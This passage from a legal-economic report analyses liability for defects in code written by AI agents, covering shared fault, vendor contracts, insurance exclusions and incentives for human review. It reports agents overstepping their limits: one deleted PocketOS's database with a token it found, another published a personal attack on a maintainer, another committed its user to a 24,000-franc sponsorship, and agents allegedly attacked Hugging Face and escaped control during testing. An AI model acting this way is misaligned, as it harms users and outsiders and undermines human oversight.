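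Opacity is a bigger problem when the claim is that a model developer should have tested its model more thoroughly. The patient would have to show that more testing would have revealed the model's tendency to write duplicate reminders, and that the developer would then have fixed it or delayed the release. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks this difficulty is a reason to impose strict liability on developers. Ramakrishnan would rely on the inferences that courts already allow when a defendant's negligence is clear. Those inferences may be enough for a model that repeatedly encourages suicide, but they are much weaker for one that occasionally writes duplicate reminders.

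## How is liability shared among the firm, its staff, the toolmaker and the model developer?

Several parties can be liable for one injury. In the clinic case, the programmer merged the reminder change without reading it, and the scheduling company decided how much the programmer had to merge. The toolmaker sold the agent that wrote the double reminder, and the model developer trained the model it runs on. The injured patient can sue all of them together and ask the court to divide the fault.

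### Why the deployer is usually the first target

The patient would normally claim first against the scheduling company, whose name is on the app. Negligence is also easiest to prove against this company because it owes a duty to people who follow its reminders, it holds the record showing that the review was missing, and few steps separate the merge from the overdose. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK taskforce's view is that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. "User" here includes a company that uses AI in its business.

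A claimant who sues only the company may not recover all the damages. Many American states let a defendant blame someone who is not being sued, and the jury may assign that absent party a share of the fault. The claimant then cannot collect that share of the damages. Lawyers call this the "empty chair" defence. California bars defendants from blaming the AI itself, but they can still use this defence to blame other people and companies. The patient's lawyer therefore has a reason to sue the toolmaker and the model developer too, even if the case against them is weaker.

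If the company pays the patient in full, it can try to recover part of the money from the others. In England this is called a claim for contribution, and the company must show that the other party was also liable to the patient.

### The employee who approved the change

The programmer can also be personally liable, because vicarious liability lets the patient sue the employer without releasing the employee. Claimants rarely pursue employees, who usually have much less money than their employers. California also requires employers to reimburse employees for losses they incur in doing their jobs, so a programmer who had to pay the patient could normally recover the money from the company.

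English law gives employees less protection. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into a workmate. The employer's insurers paid for the injury and then sued the driver in the employer's name, and the House of Lords let them recover the money. Insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had acted deliberately or colluded with the injured person, but that agreement is voluntary.

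Employees are most exposed when the employer cannot pay. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an employed surveyor had signed a careless valuation of a house. The employer went bankrupt and its insurance no longer covered the claim, so the buyer sued the surveyor, and the Court of Appeal held him personally liable. The buyer could recover a purely financial loss because the surveyor had signed a report on which the buyer was likely to rely. A programmer who approves a merge tells the clinic nothing, so the clinic probably could not recover its lost revenue from the programmer, but the injured patient would not face that obstacle because physical injury is not a purely financial loss.

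A reviewer can also take the blame for a process that somebody else designed badly and that the reviewer had little control over. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators criticised both the safety driver's inattention and Uber's weak safety procedures. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

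Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, gives three reasons why companies put a person "in the loop" of an AI system's decisions. The system may not work without one, the person may be there to catch its mistakes, or the company may want someone to absorb the liability. One person can serve all three purposes. A programmer who approves 40 changes a day because a manager counts merges may catch an occasional bug, but will also be the only human named in the record when a bad change gets through.

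In a negligence suit, blaming the programmer does little to help the scheduling company, which is vicariously liable for its employee's negligence anyway. The patient could also argue that the company was itself careless in setting up a review process that nobody could carry out properly. The programmer's nominal approval may protect the toolmaker more than the company, because the toolmaker can say that a qualified person accepted the code.

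Tschider argues that it is unfair to shift liability to people who cannot understand an AI system or correct it in time. The argument applies better to someone supervising a fast machine than to a programmer reading a finished change. It is much stronger if the programmer could have understood the change but had only two minutes to approve it.

### What the toolmaker owes

A toolmaker must take reasonable care to warn users about dangers they would not otherwise recognise. Telling programmers that AI-written code may contain mistakes achieves little, because nearly all of them know it already. A warning that a particular agent sometimes deletes files without being asked would be more useful.

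Good design could help more than either warning. An agent could separately list any changes the user did not request, or stop before adding code that deletes files. In the clinic case, a programmer who had no time to read the whole change might still have noticed a one-line note that the new code removes files from patients' phones.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that would turn such precautions into duties for companies that build agents. It has four requirements:

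- Before a high-risk action, the agent must describe the action and get the user's confirmation. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect outsiders.
- When it makes a recommendation on which someone might rely, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it must check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
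- Whoever controls the logging must keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, the court may hold that against them.

Yao illustrates the first requirement with a case from March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman, who eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Asking him to confirm the sponsorship first would have prevented the problem.

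A court could check fairly easily whether an agent had these features, without judging how a model reasons. But Yao concedes that nobody has tested whether the features work, and that users may get used to confirming everything. Programmers already click "approve" on changes they have not read, so requiring a second click on every merge would probably change little. A request that appears only when the code deletes files or alters a dose would be harder to ignore.

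Users can also switch such requests off. Yao would count that choice against a user who knew the risk, but would not let it excuse every design. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post. Yao would ask how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted, and whether the system should have required a check before publishing claims about a real person.

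Yao also compares someone who gives an agent a goal to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods, so Yao would instead hold liable whoever built or deployed the agent without adequate limits. The comparison works well for Heyneman, who was asleep while the agent negotiated. It should not help the scheduling company much, because clients remain liable for their own carelessness, and the company released finished work that it could have inspected.

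### Does the missing check excuse the toolmaker?

The toolmaker can reply that a professional was supposed to check the code. English law has recognised a version of this argument since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which established the modern law of negligence. In that case, Lord Atkin described the duty a manufacturer owes consumers when goods reach them with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Agents' code can be examined, but later courts have tended to ask whether the manufacturer had good reason to expect an examination that would reveal the fault.

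American drug makers have a similar defence. If they adequately warn the prescribing doctor, they may not have to warn the patient. Yao thinks the same reasoning could protect a company that clearly tells lawyers or doctors where an AI system's answers come from and how uncertain they are. The professional would then be responsible for verifying the answers.

*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) argues that a lawyer's failure to verify should reduce the vendor's liability without ending it. Its example is an April 2026 case in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, removed a court-appointed lawyer from an appeal and denied the lawyer payment. The lawyer had admitted that CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters research tool, fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases. The client lost their lawyer partway through the appeal, but nobody brought Thomson Reuters into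 any proceeding.

Austin Litle and colleagues would make such vendors strictly liable if they chose a design that can invent legal authorities when they could feasibly have used one that cannot. They would also hold vendors to their marketing claims about reliability. In their view, a vendor cannot rely on the lawyer's judgment if its marketing discouraged the lawyer from considering the risk.

They have the better argument on causation. Another person's carelessness ordinarily breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable or extraordinary, and a company that advertises how much reviewing time its agent saves can foresee that customers will review less. The chain is more likely to break if the programmer noticed the double reminder and released the work anyway.

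Their design argument is harder to apply to code. A research tool can be restricted to quoting real documents, but nobody knows how to build an agent that writes only correct software. To show a design defect, the patient would need to identify a more specific flaw, such as a missing safeguard against unrequested deletions.

Lawsuits over Tesla's driver-assistance software show that a driver's failure to supervise can defeat a claim against the toolmaker or only reduce its liability. According to Tschider, Tesla defeated most of the early claims by relying on manuals that told drivers to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel. But in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200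 million in punitive damages.

### How vendors' terms change the result

The toolmaker's contract may matter more to the scheduling company than any of these arguments, because such contracts usually make the customer responsible for checking the work and often cap the toolmaker's liability at an amount linked to the fees the customer pays.

Suppose the company pays the toolmaker $40 a month for each of ten programmers, and the contract caps the toolmaker's liability at one year's fees. If the patient's injury costs $1 million and the toolmaker is 20% to blame, the company might claim $200,000 from the toolmaker without the cap. The cap limits that to $4,800.

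AI vendors sometimes promise to cover their customers' legal losses, but usually for risks other than defective work. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against claims that the output of its Copilot assistants infringed copyright. Such a promise would not help a company whose app sent a patient two reminders.

The customer may even have to cover the vendor's losses. Tschider gives a sample clause that requires a factory to protect its robot supplier from claims caused by the factory's failure to meet the requirements in the robot's manual. If the scheduling company had accepted a similar clause and the toolmaker's manual required human review, the company could have to pay the toolmaker's share of the damages as well as its own because it merged the change unread.

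Tschider wants courts to refuse to enforce these transfers against individuals, but not against sophisticated organisations. A company that sells software would probably count as sophisticated, while a clinic manager who builds an app alone might not. In either case, the patient can still sue the toolmaker.

### What the model developer owes

The taskforce doubts that model developers owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, but how much this protects them depends on how broadly a court describes the use. Developers train, test and advertise their models for writing software, so they would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable. They could more plausibly say that they never anticipated their models writing a medication reminder for this clinic app, or tested them on that task.

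Pinsent Masons reports that, under the taskforce's other guidance, greater autonomy makes a developer's liability more likely, but a more general purpose makes the developer less likely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of its system. Both factors can apply to a coding agent, which can be highly autonomous and built on a very general model. The scheduling company is careless rather than malicious, so the guidance on misuse does not directly apply, but a court might share the concern behind it, that a developer cannot police every use of its model. A&O Shearman reports that developers could also face liability if they have created a "source of danger". That would fit a model with a known tendency to destroy data better than one that occasionally writes a bug.

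The patient would also have to separate the model's faults from the tool's, because toolmakers write their own instructions for the model and decide which files and systems it can reach. An expert could test this by running the same model in several tools. If the double reminder appeared in all of them, that would be evidence against the model developer, while a bug in only one tool would point to the toolmaker.

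Congress could change the developer's liability by statute. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would clearly cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, but it is less clear that a bug that harms a patient would count as the model's action if a programmer had chosen to release the code.

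### The current lawsuits against AI developers

No court has yet settled how liability for AI agents' defective work is shared. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question. The most prominent pending cases concern other kinds of harm.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a federal case in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later, Dela Torre's lawyer said the settlement could not be reopened. According to the insurer, Nippon Life, Dela Torre then consulted ChatGPT, fired the lawyers and used the chatbot to write more than 60 court filings, one of which included a fabricated citation.

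Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its product. Nippon also cites OpenAI's own description of the agents in the July cyberattack as "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in October 2026.

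Nippon complains mostly about having to answer the filings at all, an expense it would have had even if every citation had been correct. The injured patient, by contrast, wants to show that the scheduling company's work should have been better. Negligence does not require intent, so a win for OpenAI on intent would not defeat the patient's claim.

The Californian suits over agents' intrusions have less to do with defective work. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of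 stonewalling the state's investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

Bonta is seeking court orders and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). In the separate November suit against five AI companies, four organisations, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, are asking for an injunction. Neither suit seeks damages for anyone injured by defective work. The intrusions at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, so no customer had finished work to review.

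These cases could still influence later claims. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models might take destructive actions to finish a task. If a court agrees, a firm whose data an agent destroyed could cite that ruling. The developer would reply that the test models lacked the safeguards in its released products.

### Who could be sued over PocketOS?

At least four companies might share the blame for the deletion of PocketOS's database. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which firms use to test software before release. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created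 the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says nobody at the firm knew it could also delete live data.

| Possible defendant | What a claimant might allege | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, if its customers sued | It left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere | Railway did not warn it how much the token could do |
| The company that sells Cursor | It advertised safeguards against destructive actions, and they failed | The customer controlled what the agent could reach |
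| Railway, the cloud provider | Its system deleted live data without confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume | The request carried a valid token, and its documentation said that wiping a volume deletes the backups |
| Anthropic | Its model took a destructive step that nobody had requested | It supplied a general-purpose model and did not control the token or the backups |

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The logs of its commands would be more reliable evidence than this list, because a model's account of its behaviour may not reflect what caused it. Under Yao's approach, the court would treat the logged commands as an unauthorised way of doing an authorised task, and would focus on why nothing required the agent to ask first.

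Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data. The company acknowledged that its system had deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo the deletion, and has since changed that behavior. American courts generally do not let claimants use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. The recovery reduced the possible damages, which would now mostly be for the outage and the work of reconstructing bookings by hand. These losses are largely financial, so the contracts between the companies may settle most of the claims before any court divides the fault.

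If PocketOS sued, its own carelessness would count against it. In most American states, a similar firm that lost $1 million and was found 40% to blame could recover $600,000. Many of those states would award it nothing if its share of the blame rose above 50%, and a few others bar any claimant who is even slightly at fault. English courts would reduce the damages by whatever amount they considered just. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce's examples of a claimant's fault include ignoring an AI system's warnings and failing to intervene when errors first appear.

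### Dividing a $1 million loss

After a court sets the shares, the claimant still has to collect the money. Suppose the injured patient's loss is $1 million, made up of $600,000 for medical costs and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the scheduling company (including its programmer), 20% on the toolmaker, 10% on the model developer and none on the patient.

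The division is simple if every defendant can pay, but if the company is insolvent, how much the patient can collect from the others depends on local law. In some US states, each defendant owes only its own share (several liability). In England and some other US states, the patient can collect the full amount from any defendant, who may then seek contributions from the others (joint and several liability). California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering.

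| Who bears the loss | Everyone can pay | Company insolvent, several liability | Company insolvent, joint and several liability | Company insolvent, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling company (70%) | $700,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Toolmaker (20%) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $666,667 | $480,000 |
| Model developer (10%) | $100,000 | $100,000 | $333,333 | $240,000 |
| Patient | $0 | $700,000 | $0 | $280,000 |

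In the last two columns, the toolmaker and the model developer are assumed to divide the company's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault. In California they must cover all $600,000 of the economic loss but only $120,000 for pain and suffering, which matches their combined 30% of the fault, so the patient receives $720,000.

Joint and several liability can seem harsh on a model developer that was 10% to blame and pays a third of the loss. If the toolmaker were insolvent too, the developer would owe the whole $1 million. The usual justification is that someone has to bear the share an insolvent defendant can't pay, and a careless defendant has a weaker claim to be spared than a blameless patient. But the rule helps the patient only if at least one solvent defendant was at fault. If the toolmaker and the model developer had both taken reasonable care, neither would owe anything in negligence,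 even if the scheduling company could not pay.

The table also assumes that the programmer has no money. A programmer with savings or a house would still be personally liable to the patient after the company failed, and the right to reimbursement from the insolvent company would be worth very little.

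## Do these rules give firms enough reason to review?

Liability gives a firm a financial reason to review its agents' work only if the firm expects to pay for the harm that review would prevent. The scheduling company in the clinic case might not expect to. Its contract may cap what the clinic can recover, some victims never sue, and a company with few assets could not pay a large award. The threat of a claim from an injured patient is probably still enough reason to spend half an hour reviewing a medication reminder, but the threat of liability is too weak to justify reviewing many less dangerous changes.

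### How liability encourages care

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by the behaviour it encourages. They say a firm takes efficient care when it minimises the combined cost of its precautions and the remaining harm. In the earlier hypothetical example of the Hand formula, a change had a 2% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and a $60 review caught 60% of defects. Suppose a second $60 review would catch half of the defects the first one missed.

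| Care taken | Cost of care | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| One review | $60 | $80 | $140 |
| Two reviews | $120 | $40 | $160 |

Either rule makes one review the company's cheapest choice, which is also the efficient choice here. Under strict liability, the company pays for its precautions and for all the harm, so it chooses the option with the lowest total cost. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it was careless. Its only cost is $60 if it reviews the change once, but if it skips the review, it must pay for the losses that a review would have prevented, which average $120.

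Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both can lead a firm to take efficient care, but they differ in how much activity they encourage. Suppose the reviewed change is worth $30 to the company after the cost of the review, and nothing to anyone else. Releasing it would still leave $80 of expected harm, more than the change is worth. Under strict liability the company would lose $50 by releasing the change, so it would hold it back. Under negligence the company has taken reasonable care, so it can release the change and keep the $30 while other people bear the $80.

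Negligence does little to limit how much work a firm releases. If a company doubles its output and reviews every change properly, it doubles the harm from defects its reviewers miss and pays for none of it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would find a careful driver negligent for choosing that route.

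Ramakrishnan thinks scholars exaggerate this limit, because courts can treat the decision to do something dangerous as careless in itself. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball hit a woman, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A court could similarly decide that no amount of review would have made a particular dosage calculator safe enough to release. But that reasoning applies to a single dangerous product, and it is hard to imagine a judge telling a firm that released 10,000 properly reviewed changes that it should have stopped at 8,000.

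### Who should face the stricter rule?

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) applies this theory to developers, deployers and victims. People who don't know that an AI system is involved, like the patients in the clinic case, can't protect themselves from it, so making them bear the loss doesn't prevent harm. Developers choose the training data and the safeguards, and Herbosch would make them strictly liable unless a deployer caused the harm through an informed choice or society at large receives much of the benefit.

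Deployers would be liable only for negligence, but courts would expect more care from those who knew more. A doctor who uses a simple diagnostic tool and has read about its error rate would face something close to strict liability. The scheduling company would also face a demanding standard, because its programmers can read the code and know that agents make mistakes.

Under these rules, a deployer could benefit from knowing less. A firm that never reads the toolmaker's warnings, or employs nobody who can understand them, might argue that its choice was poorly informed. Courts could prevent this by asking what the firm could have learned at a reasonable cost. Herbosch also concedes that the Hand formula limits what courts can demand. The victim bears any harm that remains after reasonable precautions, unless someone else is liable.

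According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for model developers partly because some failures come from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court cannot name the precaution the developer should have taken. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne similarly asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for companies that use agents if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders.

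Ramakrishnan replies that in the cases found so far, no AI developer has argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and that developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. A developer that admitted releasing something it could not control would risk punitive damages. This is a good answer for a model that steals or encourages suicide, but it works less well for ordinary bugs, because a deployer can respectably say that its programmer read the code and missed one. The patient who took a double dose would then recover nothing in negligence, however large the company's profits.

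A better objection to strict liability is that it makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes without rewarding it for all the good it does. Suppose the company repairs a security flaw that attackers could have used to reach other firms' computers. If the repair contains a bug that careful review missed, strict liability makes the company pay for the resulting harm, but nobody pays the company for the attacks it prevented. The company might then release too few repairs. Herbosch suggests subsidies or insurance schemes for such cases. The objection hardly applies to the reminder function, since the clinics already pay for most of its benefits.

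### When skipping review pays

All of this assumes that the firm pays what it legally owes. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch explains that a company may skip a safety measure if it costs more than the expected liability claims. A firm could easily skip even the $60 review if customers and outsiders bear the whole $10,000 loss.

| What the company expects to pay | Liability that review saves | Cheaper choice |
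|---|---|---|
| The full loss | $120 | Review |
| A tenth of the loss, because of a contractual cap | $12 | Skip |
| The full loss, but only 30% of victims recover | $36 | Skip |
| A tenth of the loss to 30% of victims | $3.60 | Skip |

The review prevents $120 of expected harm in every row. The company has a financial reason to review only if it expects to pay for at least half of that harm.

The 30% is an assumption, but many victims would likely recover nothing. Someone whose phone loses its photographs may blame the phone rather than the app. Someone who identifies the app may find that a lawyer costs more than the claim is worth, or may be unable to prove that a reviewer would have noticed the defect.

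The rule on proving causation can remove the incentive to review completely. Suppose every defect is equally hard to spot, and a reviewer has a 40% chance of catching each one. Review would then cost $60 and prevent $80 of expected loss, so reasonable care requires it. But no claimant could show that a review would *probably* have caught the defect, so a firm that never reviewed anything would win every case. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which multiplies the loss by the probability that proper care would have prevented it. The firm would pay 40% of each loss, or $80 on average, and review would be worthwhile again. But if courts applied the rule consistently, a claimant who now recovers the whole loss by showing a 70% chance that review would have caught the defect would receive only 70% of it.

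The company has a much stronger incentive to review dangerous changes. If an overdose would cause $500,000 of harm, the $60 review is worth its cost when the chance of the overdose is above 1 in 5,000. If only 30% of victims recover damages, the company has a financial reason to review once the chance exceeds about 1 in 1,500. The risk from a newly rewritten medication reminder is probably above both thresholds, and no contract with the clinic can cap what an injured patient recovers. The incentive is more likely to be too weak for changes like the shared calendar code, where a defect costs clinics revenue but injures nobody.

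A defect also costs the firm money even without a lawsuit. If each serious defect led to $4,000 in emergency repairs and lost customers, review would save another $48 on average. That saving and the $12 of liability left under the cap would together just cover the cost of the review. Publicity may matter even more. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters firms more than the damages do. But customers can punish only the failures they hear about and can trace to the right firm.

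The programmer who decides whether to read a change usually bears none of these costs either. If managers reward the number of merges, the programmer has a personal reason to skip the review even when reviewing it would save the company money. Liability changes that decision only if the company accounts for the risk in its targets, for example by allowing time to review high-risk changes.

### Firms that cannot pay

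In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed another weakness. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. Suppose a start-up with assets of $200,000 releases a medication app that has a 1% chance of causing $2 million of injuries. The expected harm is $20,000, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $2,000.

A review with a 60% chance of catching the dangerous bug would prevent $12,000 of expected harm. It would save the start-up only $1,200 under strict liability, but it could save the full $2,000 under negligence, because a start-up that took reasonable care would owe nothing even if the bug got through. The start-up will therefore pay for a $1,500 review under negligence but not under strict liability, and it will skip a $3,000 review under either rule.

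Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning to defend negligence for model developers. In the example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion must choose between two ways of releasing a model, each with a 1% risk of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. If the more dangerous release is also more profitable, strict liability gives the developer no reason to avoid it, since either disaster would bankrupt the company. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves the developer's chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. Negligence also gives the company's lawyers an argument for caution that managers might listen to.

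The advantage of a negligence rule depends on managers considering the risk of ruin. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, argues that they tend to put extreme risks aside because the costs are so large. A firm that already faces ruin may become more reckless, which economists call gambling for resurrection. If the start-up expects to lose a $2 million lawsuit, it may rush out new features in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has nothing left to lose if they fail. A richer firm can deliberately create the same problem by selling its riskiest product through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

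### How liability can make firms less careful

If courts accept an approval as proof of review, a firm can get the legal benefit of a $60 review for about 56 cents, by having a programmer who earns $100 an hour click "approve" after 20 seconds. That approval would make the patient no safer. Judges can limit this by checking timestamps and asking the approver what the code does, but they see only the few changes that lead to a lawsuit.

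A proper review can also create evidence against the firm. Suppose a programmer writes that the new function might send two reminders, and a manager releases it anyway to meet a deadline. The comment proves that the company knew of the danger, which could support punitive damages. To avoid creating such evidence, a manager might tell reviewers to raise doubts by phone or to review the work less closely.

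That would usually leave a firm worse off. The company could have fixed the double reminder in minutes, for far less than the injury would cost it. It can't easily hide the fault either, because the version history preserves the code. A firm with no notes also has little evidence to show a court if it did take care. The temptation is greater where a problem would be expensive to fix and a victim would struggle to discover it.

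Ramakrishnan worries most about this temptation among model developers. A developer that investigates its model's risks may produce the evidence a claimant needs to prove causation, and may reveal that it knew about the danger. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same reason not to test their products. Regulators can require tests of chemicals and cars, but American law requires much less of AI developers. Society also relies unusually heavily on these companies to discover what their models can do, because few outsiders have the expertise or access.

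Strict liability would not solve this problem. A developer would no longer fear evidence that it had been careless, except where juries could use it to justify punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. But it would fear evidence of causation even more, because a claimant would have to prove little else. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release its model for download or keep it on its own servers, where it can log how people use it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in an attack, the victims may never be able to show which model was responsible. The developer therefore faces less legal risk if it chooses the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it at least has to worry that a jury will find that choice unreasonable.

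Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make developers pay extra damages if they cause harm without having taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the danger, or without having hired independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts. These measures would still leave developers with some reason not to investigate, so Ramakrishnan concludes that independent experts or officials need legal power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

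The case for such oversight is weaker for most deployers. A scheduling company that reviews its own code mainly finds bugs it can fix easily, whereas an AI developer may find that its model has a dangerous tendency nobody knows how to remove.

### What insurers are doing

Insurance can weaken the incentive to review, because the insurer pays for the firm's mistakes. It can also strengthen that incentive if insurers charge careful firms less or refuse to cover careless ones. American insurers have often influenced safety this way. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the body behind many of the country's fire codes and that car insurers fund influential crash tests.

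Many insurers have started by excluding AI risk. Business policies used to cover most AI losses by default, because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the company that drafts America's standard liability forms introduced optional exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes one that removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including AI that writes code. A narrower exclusion applies only to a firm's products and completed work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

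CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. A lawyer Jergler interviewed in July said nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

If the scheduling company's policy contained the broad exclusion, its insurer would probably refuse to pay for the overdose, because an agent wrote the reminder code. The company could argue that the real cause was the programmer's decision to merge the code without reading it. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to resolve ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes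 the head of a large insurance broker warning of "real confusion and uncertainty".

The exclusion seems to apply whether or not anyone reviewed the code, so the company could not keep its cover by reviewing more. A wealthy company would still have a stronger reason to review, because it would have to pay claims itself. A poor company would just have less money to compensate the patient.

Insurers have reasons to be cautious. Lyons notes that one AI error can repeat thousands of times, as when a faulty inspection system on a production line passes an entire batch of defective goods. CSIS adds that insurers usually can't see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards exist, so they can't charge careless firms more. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers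 had suffered AI-related losses. It also predicts disputes over which policy should pay when a customer blames the developer and the developer blames the way the customer set up the agent.

Some insurers now sell AI cover separately. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American insurers focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

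A few insurers also examine how customers supervise their AI. CSIS reports that the reinsurer Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and covers its performance, and that underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance before they offer cover. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* (2026), insurers look for good audit trails and a person who can override the model. An underwriter at Westfield Specialty called human oversight "a massive benefit and risk mitigator", but wanted the overseer to be trained to notice when a system exceeds its task.

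These conditions could encourage proportional review, but only if insurers check firms' answers. A firm whose programmers approve everything in 20 seconds can truthfully say that a human approves every change. CSIS credits cyber insurers' requirements with shaping how companies protected their computers, but says the market matured over 20 years without developing a way to verify that the protections worked. An insurer of agent-written software could do better by having its own experts review a sample of approved high-risk changes again.

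### Does liability change what firms do?

The best evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Zabinski and Black found that after several American states capped malpractice damages, preventable injuries in their hospitals rose relative to those in other states. That suggests the threat of full damages had been making hospitals safer. Frakes and Gruber found that military hospitals spent about 5% less on active-duty patients, who cannot sue, than on patients who can, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of what doctors do because of liability therefore seems to protect the doctor more than the patient.

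Both effects are likely in software. The threat of a lawsuit might lead the scheduling company to read its reminder code, but also to collect signatures on hundreds of colour changes. Collecting those signatures would do more harm than good if it left reviewers less time to read the reminder code.

The evidence on products is less encouraging. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that lawsuits may add little safety to widely sold products, because regulators and customers already punish dangerous ones. They cited studies that found lawsuits had little effect on the safety of products such as cars and small aircraft. Their reasoning applies less well to unreviewed code, because no regulator inspects an ordinary scheduling app and a clinic using one cannot tell whether anyone reviewed the latest update.

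Lawsuits can also improve safety by uncovering information. Ramakrishnan cites a study by Reynolds, who found that claimants' lawyers had directly helped start car recalls. To show that a car's design was unreasonable, they had to hire engineers to examine it. Similarly, suits against OpenAI over suicides allege that the company rushed a model to market despite objections from its safety staff.

There is little evidence about software itself. CrowdStrike accepted that it should release updates in stages, and Railway changed how its system deletes data after the PocketOS incident. Both acted before any court had held them liable, so they may have been motivated by embarrassment, fear of losing customers or fear of lawsuits. No study has compared how firms review agents' code under different liability rules. California's ban on blaming the AI and Europe's new product liability rules will soon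 make such comparisons possible.

### Comparing the remedies

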